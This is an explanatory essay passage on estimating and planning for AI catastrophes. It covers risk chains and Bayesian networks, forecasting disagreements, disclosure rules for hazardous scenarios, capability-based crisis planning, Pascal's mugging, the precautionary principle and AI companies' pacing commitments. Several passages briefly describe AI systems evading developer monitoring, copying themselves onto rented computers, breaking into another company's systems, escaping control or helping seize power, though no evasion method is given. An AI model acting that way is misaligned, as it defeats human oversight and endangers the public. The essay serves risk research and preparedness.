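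| Patients come to serious harm, if nobody detects them | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| All four steps | 1% | 3% | 1% |

AI triples the risk here by helping with two steps, and better detection cancels the increase. Even if every figure is somewhat wrong, a defender could use the chain to see which steps to work on.

Estimates for a chain of steps go wrong if people estimate each step separately and forget that the steps are connected. An AI that is good at breaking in is probably also good at hiding. Suppose an AI is equally likely to be strong or weak at hacking. A strong one has a 90 per cent chance of getting in and then a 90 per cent chance of avoiding detection, while a weak one has a 10 per cent chance of each. Each step has an average chance of 50 per cent, so someone who treats the steps as unrelated gets 25 per cent for both. The correct figure is 41 per cent, the average of 81 per cent for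 a strong AI and 1 per cent for a weak one.

The other method, a Bayesian network, represents such connections directly. It is a diagram with arrows from causes to effects and a probability for each effect given its causes. In the hacking example, arrows would run from the AI's strength to both steps. If investigators then learn that the AI has broken in, the chance that it is strong rises from 50 to 90 per cent, and the chance that it will avoid detection rises from 50 to 82 per cent. Someone using a chain could also have put 82 per cent in the second step, but would have needed to work out the connection first. Most current risk models assume that their parts are independent, according to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*.

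Networks are harder to fill in because an effect with ten possible causes, each present or absent, needs 1,024 probabilities, one for every combination. They also can't contain loops unless they are extended, so they are poorly suited to modelling attackers and defenders who keep responding to each other. Chains usually describe a single moment too.

The chain method is better suited to a company choosing between defences, because it shows the steps of an attack. The network method was designed for a regulator or company that wants to know whether the total risk has reached a level at which it must act, for example by pausing a release.

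Writing down AI disaster scenarios and estimating their probability both depend on scarce evidence. Scores on standard tests show that an AI has a skill, but not how often someone would use it successfully against a real target. Experts who understand both AI and, say, biological weapons are rare, so some researchers have used language models in their place, which is circular when the subject is how dangerous language models are. A handful of scenarios covers only part of the danger, so the sum of their estimated risks is closer to a minimum than a total.

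Modellers also can't check most of their results, because the catastrophes haven't happened, but they can vary each assumption and see whether the answer changes much. Real events sometimes help too. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into another company's systems, as METR reported that August, so part of a speculative scenario has now been observed.

Regulators have asked for this kind of modelling, but there is no agreed way to do it. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI calls for developers of the most advanced models to analyse and estimate systemic risks, meaning risks of large-scale harm, through risk modelling. It specifies "state of the art" methods but doesn't define them. California's law defines the harm more precisely, as involving more than 50 deaths or over $1 billion in damage, but also leaves the method largely open. As a result, two companies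 could follow the same rules and publish figures that can't be compared.

### How far to trust the probabilities

The best-known attempt to settle the overall probability by argument was the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament in 2022. In it, 80 experts and 89 superforecasters (people with outstanding records in forecasting contests) debated for months, but neither group persuaded the other. *Forecasting Existential Risks* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2023) reports that the median AI expert gave a 3 per cent chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while the median superforecaster gave 0.38 per cent.

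The superforecasters and experts have not predicted short-range AI progress well. The superforecasters gave a 2.3 per cent chance that an AI would reach the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the experts gave 8.6 per cent. An AI did so in July 2025. The experts were less wrong, but the organisers found no clear link between people's accuracy on short-range questions and their estimates of long-range risk, so a forecaster's record on AI progress is not enough to decide whose extinction estimate to believe.

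*Experts and superforecasters update their AI timelines* (2026) reports a later survey, from April and May 2026, in which both groups expected AI to have a larger impact by 2040 than they had nine months earlier. The survey question was about impact in general, so the change doesn't show that either group now thinks AI is more likely to kill everyone.

Answers also depend on the wording. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) asked one group of AI researchers for the chance that AI would cause human extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment. The median answer was 5 per cent. Another group, asked for the chance of the same outcome happening because people failed to control AI, gave a median of 10 per cent. The second event is a case of the first, so it can't be more likely. As with the Polish invasion, naming a cause may have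 reminded people of a possibility they had overlooked, or made the story too persuasive.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think governments should not base policy on such figures. In *AI Existential Risk Probabilities Are Too Unreliable to Inform Policy* (2024), they describe three ways to justify a probability. An insurer can count how often similar drivers have crashed, and an astronomer can calculate an asteroid's path from the laws of physics. For AI extinction there are no similar past events and no accepted theory, which leaves only the third way, personal judgement, and they see no good reason for governments to defer to it.

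A forecaster's record can't easily support that judgement. If a forecaster gives each of 100 unrelated disasters a 1 per cent chance of happening, there is a 37 per cent chance that none of them happens even if the forecaster is exactly right, and a 90 per cent chance if the true figure for each is only 0.1 per cent. About 300 such questions would have to pass without a disaster to cast serious doubt on the 1 per cent figure, and nobody has 300 questions that resemble AI extinction.

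One reply is that a government still makes a judgement when it refuses to put a number on the risk, because doing nothing means acting as though the risk were small enough to accept. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that governments have to choose, but prefer policies that make sense across a wide range of estimates.

Whether the disagreement matters also depends on the decision. The median expert and the median superforecaster of 2022 would both support a cheap precaution that is worth taking whenever the risk is above 0.1 per cent. They would disagree about an expensive one that is worth taking only above 1 per cent, and averaging their figures would hide that.

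The workshop paper makes a similar case for using several risk models together. Two models might give very different totals for yearly damage and still rank better detection above stronger passwords. That shared ranking helps someone choose a defence, unless both models contain the same mistake.

Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is convincing against estimates of the overall probability of extinction. It is weaker against estimates for the steps of a particular attack, because researchers can test some of those steps. For example, they can build a realistic computer network and count how often an AI breaks into it. A government could reasonably use such results to decide which defences to buy while declining to estimate the probability of extinction.

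### Who should see the details

*AI 2027* was published in full, and the fifth step in *Dark Speculation* is to publish every scenario with its estimates. Carpenter and colleagues recognise that this could help attackers. They also worry that a misaligned AI could learn what people have prepared for and do something else, so they would keep some scenarios private. That secrecy would make it harder for outsiders to correct mistakes or contribute ideas.

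*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* proposes four levels of disclosure for research material, which also work for scenarios. The last column applies them to an invented scenario in which an AI evades its developer's monitoring system.

| Level | What people outside the project receive | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Public | Everything the law allows | The whole scenario and its estimates |
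| Public with redactions | Everything except the dangerous parts | The scenario without the method of evasion |
| Controlled access | Sensitive parts, for vetted people only | The method, for outside testers |
| Delayed release | A notice now and the material later | The method, once the developer has fixed the weakness |

Whoever wants to withhold something has to justify it to a committee. At a minimum this includes the lead researcher, a safety reviewer with no connection to the project and an outside expert. They complete a template with five parts, which for the monitoring scenario might read as follows:

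1. **Threat:** A criminal with a stolen copy of the AI could use the method, and so could an AI that learned it in training.
2. **Plausibility and harm:** The method worked in tests, and an unmonitored AI could do serious damage.
3. **Milder measures:** Readers can follow the scenario without the method, and outside testers can check it in private.
4. **Level:** The committee publishes a redacted version and gives the method to vetted testers.
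5. **Review:** The committee will meet again in six months, or sooner if the developer fixes the weakness.

If any part is missing, the committee should refuse the restriction. Its members sign a public log, which records what kind of material they have withheld and when they will review it. Anyone can challenge the decision, and at least half of the people hearing the challenge must be new. These rules should make it harder for a company to hide an embarrassing result by calling it dangerous.

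The committee isn't fully independent, since the lead researcher sits on it and may have their own reasons to publish or keep quiet. A notice in the public log that something has been withheld can also give away information, though *Epistemic Norms* treats such notices as harmless. Flyorov learned a good deal from the absence of papers on fission, and an entry that mentions a withheld method of evading a particular company's monitoring would show an attacker where to look. If the general idea of a scenario is the dangerous part, the committee could use a vaguer category or delay the entry until a defence is in place, and let an outside reviewer check the full record in the meantime.

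## Planning for AI emergencies when scenarios cannot be ranked

A government that declines to put a probability on an AI catastrophe still has to decide what to prepare for. Governments usually start with a risk register, a list of threats ranked by likelihood and impact, and prepare for those near the top. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) argues that this works badly for AI and proposes starting instead with what a government needs to be able to do in an emergency.

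### Ranking threats and planning for the top few

Suppose one threat has a 2 per cent chance each year of causing £50 billion in damage, and another has a 0.1 per cent chance of causing £500 billion. The first ranks higher because its expected damage is £1 billion a year, compared with £0.5 billion for the second. If the second threat's probability is actually 0.5 per cent, the order reverses. Experts' forecasts of when advanced AI will arrive differ by far more than this factor of five.

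Even a correct ranking can lead to the wrong preparations. Pandemic influenza topped Britain's risk register from 2008 to 2020, but the plans didn't allow for people without symptoms spreading a disease, as they did with COVID-19. Britain's national assessment also leaves out new risks that are more than two years away, or that officials expect to occur less than once in 100,000 years. Mengesha and colleagues think these rules exclude the kind of danger that advanced AI poses.

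In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026), who runs Anthropic, says he thinks the size of the risk from AI depends heavily on the choices of the people who build and govern it. He rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster. If he is right, any probability in a register assumes something about how well the government will prepare.

### Starting from what a government can do

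Capability-based planning means preparing abilities that help in many scenarios, rather than ranking scenarios and planning for the top few. American defence and homeland security planners use it, and Schneier argues similarly for spending on emergency response rather than on defences against movie-plot threats.

Mengesha and colleagues chose four kinds of danger: people losing control of an AI, AI helping someone seize power, AI-aided biological attacks and AI-aided cyberattacks. For each kind, they picked three yes-or-no questions and looked for a scenario to fit every combination of answers. For cyberattacks, they asked whether anyone intended the harm, whether only a few people had the AI, and whether it acted without human approval. They chose scenarios for variety rather than likelihood. An older American list had lacked that variety. Terrorism featured in 12 of its 15 scenarios, which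 skewed the abilities that planners drew from the list towards terrorism and away from other threats.

They also listed 65 abilities, each combining an action with a target, such as containing an AI that is already in use. In one of their examples, an unreleased model copies itself onto rented computers. A planner can ask who would notice, which agency would take charge and what law would let it order a shutdown, without guessing how likely the escape is. For each ability in each scenario, a rater then answers five questions:

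- Does the scenario create a need for it?
- Could a competent government improvise it in time?
- Would the response fail without it?
- How much would it help?
- How much harm would using it do?

The full table would have 65 abilities and 28 scenarios, or 1,820 combinations. The team had time to rate only 13 abilities, each at most twice, and they call the results illustrative. They judged that governments would have to prepare 12 of the 13 in advance. The shortage was worst for loss of control and seizures of power, because existing institutions could handle more of the biological and cyber scenarios.

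Mengesha and colleagues then compared several rules for choosing abilities. Coordinating institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked at or near the top under most of them. The exception was a rule that counted only abilities that could stop the crisis. Under that rule, coordinating institutions qualified in only 4 per cent of scenarios, while containing an AI already in use qualified in 32 per cent, the highest share. If a fuller study found the same broad agreement among the rules, a government could start preparing before deciding how much risk to accept.

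A public list of missing abilities could also be an attention hazard. Mengesha and colleagues reply that their scenarios come from published sources and that an adversary could work out the gaps anyway. This is convincing for a general list but less so for the audits of particular countries that they recommend next. Governments should probably keep the detailed audit results private.

### Four scenarios and four abilities

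A small example shows how an ability can be worth buying when nobody can rank the scenarios. Suppose each ability costs £1 billion and lasts ten years, and at most one of the four scenarios will happen in that time. The top row shows the damage without preparation, and the other rows show how much of that damage each ability would prevent. All figures are invented and in billions of pounds.

| | AI escapes control | AI-aided epidemic | AI attack on power grid | Company seizes power using AI |
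|---|---|---|---|---|
| Damage without preparation | 500 | 300 | 100 | 200 |
| Lead agency with rehearsed contacts | 20 | 30 | 25 | 20 |
| Power to cut off rented computers | 70 | 0 | 30 | 10 |
| Fast vaccine production | 0 | 60 | 0 | 0 |
| Manual controls for the grid | 0 | 0 | 50 | 0 |

The lead agency would prevent at least £20 billion of damage in any of the four scenarios. It is worth its cost if there is more than a 5 per cent chance that one of them will happen, however that chance is divided among them. With a 10 per cent chance, it saves between £2 billion and £3 billion on average. The vaccine plant's average saving could be anything from nothing to £6 billion, depending on how much of that 10 per cent is the chance of the epidemic.

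The method reduces the need for forecasts, but the planner still needs a rough idea of the chance that any of the four will happen. Mengesha and colleagues also acknowledge that giving every scenario equal weight isn't neutral, because a list with many cyberattacks favours defences against cyberattacks.

The agency also has an advantage only if it helps in every scenario. If allies of the company seizing power ran the agency, the agency might prevent nothing or even help the company.

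A more serious problem is that an ability may be useless on its own. In the pilot, some loss-of-control scenarios needed 12 of the 13 abilities at once, and Mengesha and colleagues warn that a government with only some of them may effectively have none. For example, detecting an escaped AI does little good if the agency can't shut down the computers it runs on. Planners would then have to compare whole packages of abilities, which takes much more work than comparing the rows of a table.

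### Dangers that need their own prevention

An emergency response can do little about some dangers. The main defence against mirror bacteria is for scientists never to make them. An emergency plan would also come too late if an AI had already taken control, as happens in one ending of *AI 2027*.

The pilot included a scenario about a race to build AGI in which none of the 13 abilities was indispensable. Mengesha and colleagues suggest that their list may have a gap, or that the problem doesn't call for an emergency response. Their method also doesn't cover when a government should spend the money. A planner needs some other rule to decide on prevention and on which abilities to buy first.

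### Expected value and Pascal's mugging

The standard rule is to choose the option with the highest expected value, found by multiplying each possible benefit by its probability and adding the results. If each scenario in the table has a 2.5 per cent chance, the power to cut off computers saves £2.75 billion on average and the agency about £2.4 billion. If the escaped AI has a 1 per cent chance and the others 3 per cent each, the cut-off saves £1.9 billion and the agency £2.45 billion. The total chance is 10 per cent in both cases, so the ranking depends on how that total is split among the scenarios, which is a guess nobody can check.

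Very large stakes cause a different problem. Suppose the cut-off also lowers the chance of human extinction by one in ten billion. With eight billion people alive, that prevents 0.8 expected deaths, which would hardly affect the decision. But *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, by Thorstad, quotes Bostrom's estimate that the loss from extinction would exceed the value of 10^16 human lives, most of them in the future. If those lives count, the same reduction saves a million expected lives. At £1 million a life, that is worth £1 trillion, twice the damage from the worst scenario in the table. Any ability with even a far-fetched connection to human survival would then take priority over every ability without one.

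Philosophers call the extreme version of this Pascal's mugging, after Blaise Pascal's argument that even a small chance of an infinite reward in heaven justifies believing in God. Eliezer Yudkowsky named it in 2007. In *Pascal's Mugging*, a stranger demands five dollars and threatens to use magic powers to kill a vast number of people if refused. Writing that number out in full would take more atoms than the universe contains, but a few symbols can express it, so the stranger can always raise the stakes faster than the listener's doubts grow. Yudkowsky wanted to know how to stop an AI from being swayed by such threats, and said he had no satisfactory answer.

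*Pascal's mugging* (Bostrom, 2009) describes a case that uses only finite numbers. Pascal values his wallet at one happy day. He thinks there is a one in ten quadrillion chance that a mugger with supposed magic powers will keep a promise, so the mugger promises him 1,000 quadrillion happy days in exchange for the wallet. The expected gain is nearly 100 happy days, and Pascal hands over the wallet.

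Balfour's *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* gives the version closest to disaster planning. A stranger in a pub tells a descendant of Pascal that a secret group is preparing a plague, and that buying one more pint would pay the electricity bill of the only factory that can make a vaccine. The listener gives the plague a one in a billion chance and the story about the pint one in a million, so the chance that both are true is one in a quadrillion. With ten quadrillion future lives at stake, buying the pint saves ten lives on average. The listener then objects that humanity will almost certainly die out later anyway. That reduces the average to a tenth of a life, which is still a large benefit for the price of a pint.

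Balfour's mugger adds that anyone can invent a similar story about any choice, including where to shop. Someone who followed the expected-value rule strictly would change their behavior in response to new scenarios that other people made up, even if no evidence supported them.

AI risk as a whole is a poor example of Pascal's mugging. Even the superforecasters' median estimate of a 0.38 per cent chance of extinction by 2100 implies about 30 million expected deaths among eight billion people, without counting future generations. Pascal's mugging is a problem for precautions justified only by a tiny effect on an enormous future.

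### Answers to the mugger

One answer is that opposite stories cancel out, since refusing the mugger might just as easily save everyone. Balfour's mugger replies that two far-fetched stories are unlikely to have exactly the same probability, and when the stakes are enormous, even the smallest difference is enough to decide what to do.

The economist Robin Hanson suggested that the more people a claim says one person can affect, the less probable the listener should think it. The mugger then gains nothing by raising the stakes. According to Wikipedia's *Pascal's mugging*, Yudkowsky objected that this rule could also penalise claims that are probable enough to act on. Under it, Szilard might have had to doubt in 1939 that a few physicists' papers could affect millions of people.

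A government could also ignore probabilities below some limit. *Probabilities Small Enough To Ignore* proposes a more principled version of this, but still describes the limit as partly arbitrary. The result also depends on how finely planners divide a danger. If they ignore anything below one in a million, and someone describes 5,000 separate pathways with a chance of one in two million each, they will ignore a combined risk of about 1 in 400. They should therefore apply any limit to broad kinds of catastrophe rather than to individual scenarios.

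Another option is to say that extra lives or happy years add less and less value, so that total value never exceeds some maximum. This would stop the mugger, but Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, show that it has a drawback. In their example, a dying person has a ticket for one more year of happy life. A devil offers ten times as many years in exchange for a 0.1 per cent lower chance of getting them, then repeats the offer. Each trade looks excellent, but after 50,000 trades the chance of living even another day is below one in 10^21.

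Beckstead and Thomas prove that any theory of such choices must have at least one of three unattractive features: recklessness, timidity or nontransitivity. A reckless theory favors giving up any certain benefit for a tiny chance of a sufficiently large one. A timid theory sometimes favors passing up an arbitrarily large gain to avoid a tiny extra risk. A nontransitive theory can rank A above B, and B above C, without ranking A above C. Setting a maximum value makes a theory timid. Beckstead and Thomas find this especially hard to accept for bad outcomes, because another year of suffering doesn't seem less bad after many others.

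For a public body, some timidity seems the easiest of these to accept, since a reckless one would have to give its budget to whoever claimed the highest stakes. Planners can also apply stricter tests to the estimates. *Fundamental Physics, Existential Risks and Human Futures* (2026) recommends that before acting on such a calculation, people set a minimum for the probability and a maximum for the impact, and look for other hypotheses with similar or higher expected stakes. The mugger in the pub fails this test because nobody can give a credible minimum for the probability that his story is true. Because the argument behind an estimate may itself be wrong, a credible minimum is also hard to give for any probability as small as one in ten billion.

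### The precautionary principle

Many environmental laws rely on the precautionary principle. *The Precautionary Principle* (2006) quotes the legal scholar Cass Sunstein's wording of its weak and strong forms. The weak form holds only that governments may regulate something without decisive evidence that it is harmful. The strong form would stop any activity that might cause serious damage until scientists show that it won't.

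The weak form permits a government to acquire any of the four abilities in the table but doesn't help it choose. Sunstein (2003), in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, argues that the strong form doesn't help either, because every option carries risks, including doing nothing. The power to cut off rented computers could stop an escaped AI, but it could also shut down hospitals that use the same data centre. Taken literally, the strong form forbids both creating this power and going without it. Sunstein accepts that paying something to avoid a small chance of complete disaster makes sense, much as buying insurance does, but he objects that nobody can insure against every risk at once.

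In 2006 the philosopher Stephen Gardiner proposed a narrower principle. It tells people to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad, but only under certain conditions:

- They have no reliable probabilities.
- They care little about what they might gain beyond what the cautious option guarantees.
- The other options could lead to something unacceptable.
- The outcomes they are considering are realistic.

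A planner who follows this rule and can fund only one ability would choose the cut-off. An escaped AI is the worst scenario, and the cut-off reduces its damage from £500 billion to £430 billion, while the agency reduces it only to £480 billion. The other two abilities don't reduce it at all. The other scenarios don't affect the choice as long as they remain less damaging. Someone who added a more damaging scenario could therefore change the decision without showing that it was at all likely. Gardiner's requirement that outcomes be realistic prevents this, but deciding what is realistic takes a rough judgement of probability, which the planner lacks.

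The condition about gains also limits how far the principle applies to AI. Giving up £1 billion to avoid a disaster is easy to accept, but giving up AI development is harder for people who expect it to cure diseases. Amodei cites its benefits among his reasons for opposing a pause. Someone who thinks AI could well kill everyone may consider those benefits small by comparison, so the principle doesn't settle the disagreement between the two sides. *There is no core to precaution* (2009) questions whether any single principle can capture what people mean by caution, and argues that a few practices from navigation do so better.

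Buchak (2023), in *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments*, distinguishes ambiguity-aversion from risk-avoidance as reasons for focusing on the worst case. Ambiguity-averse people assume the probabilities are unfavourable when they can't estimate them precisely, so better forecasts could change their minds. Risk-avoiding people give extra weight to bad outcomes even when they know the odds, so better forecasts wouldn't remove their caution.

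### Robust decisions and if-then commitments

Robust decision-making looks for an option that does acceptably well across many possible futures, instead of the best one for the most likely future. One common test is regret, the difference between what an option achieves and what the best option would have achieved. If an AI escapes, the agency would prevent £20 billion of damage and the cut-off would prevent £70 billion, so a planner who bought only the agency would have a regret of £50 billion. That is the largest regret for the agency in any scenario. The largest regret is £60 billion for the cut-off, in the epidemic, and £70 billion for each of the other two abilities. By this test the agency is the best single purchase, because its largest regret is the smallest of the four.

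If planners can afford two abilities, the choice of rule matters less. They would buy the agency and the cut-off under the worst-case rule and under expected value with either set of guesses, assuming that the benefits add together. This resembles the broad agreement between rules in the pilot. Buying both also fits the two aims that Mengesha and colleagues take from this field, which are to help in many possible futures and to protect cheaply against the most severe ones.

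Robust plans also change as events unfold, so planners need to decide in advance which events should trigger a change. An if-then commitment ties an action to a stated warning sign, so nobody has to predict when the sign will appear. For example, a company might promise that if tests show its model can copy itself onto outside computers, it will stop using the model until it has better security.

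The warning must come early enough for governments to prepare. If a government needs 18 months to pass a law and train staff for the cut-off, a sign that appears six months before an escape is a year too late. The pilot found that governments could improvise very few abilities, so they would have to start building most of them well before any company reached its own threshold.

Mengesha and colleagues describe other weaknesses. Companies have set different thresholds, and outsiders cannot reliably confirm that a model has crossed one. Competition also puts a company at a disadvantage if it alone keeps a promise. Since February 2026, Anthropic's safety policy has made any slowdown conditional on its rivals taking verifiable measures.

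### A delay without an incident

In November 2026 Anthropic nevertheless delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, to January, according to an announcement by Amodei reproduced in StanislavKrym (2026), *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*. The company wanted time to protect the model's weights, the numbers a thief would need to copy it, and to make the model's behaviour match its developers' intentions more reliably. Amodei said no incident, or credible concern about one, had prompted the delay. He called six weeks very substantial in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

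Anthropic delayed one training run but did not stop its research, so the delay slows AI progress by much less than six weeks. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) reports that the AI Futures Project's model estimates a median delay of two to three days in reaching dangerous capabilities, but thinks this is slightly too low.

Better security could help against criminals, foreign spies and a model trying to copy itself out of the company's systems, and the company doesn't need to know which is most likely. The delay was therefore sensible by the standard of robust decision-making if the security work gets done, though two or three days would be a poor result if slowing progress were the only aim. Nobody outside the company has yet reported how much safer the six weeks will make the next model.

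Outsiders also can't easily tell how much Anthropic gave up. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether the company had just finished pretraining some models and would have spent the time on post-training anyway. Another replied that a whistleblower would probably expose such a public deception. In September Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, had told Fortune (2026) that AI companies needed "predictable, verifiable pacing", not "ad hoc decisions to slow down". An if-then commitment would come closer to the pacing Adler described if the company stated the required level of security before the decision and let outsiders check it.

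Amodei has proposed a rule of that kind for all leading companies. A company that trains a significantly more capable model would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to improve later ones. Anthropic will try a 14-day version. Lifland estimates that the longer wait would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. Lifland's estimates for the 14-day wait are about two weeks and four weeks, if the company kept to it throughout.

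Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, estimate that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by about four months. They used the same model of AI progress as Lifland, so their result is not independent support for his. They explain that researchers would carry on with the best model already in use, which would be only slightly behind the new one. Amodei had earlier written that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, and a 60-day wait would provide far less. The rule would also need an agreed test of "significantly greater capabilities", or a company could avoid the wait by releasing improvements in small steps.
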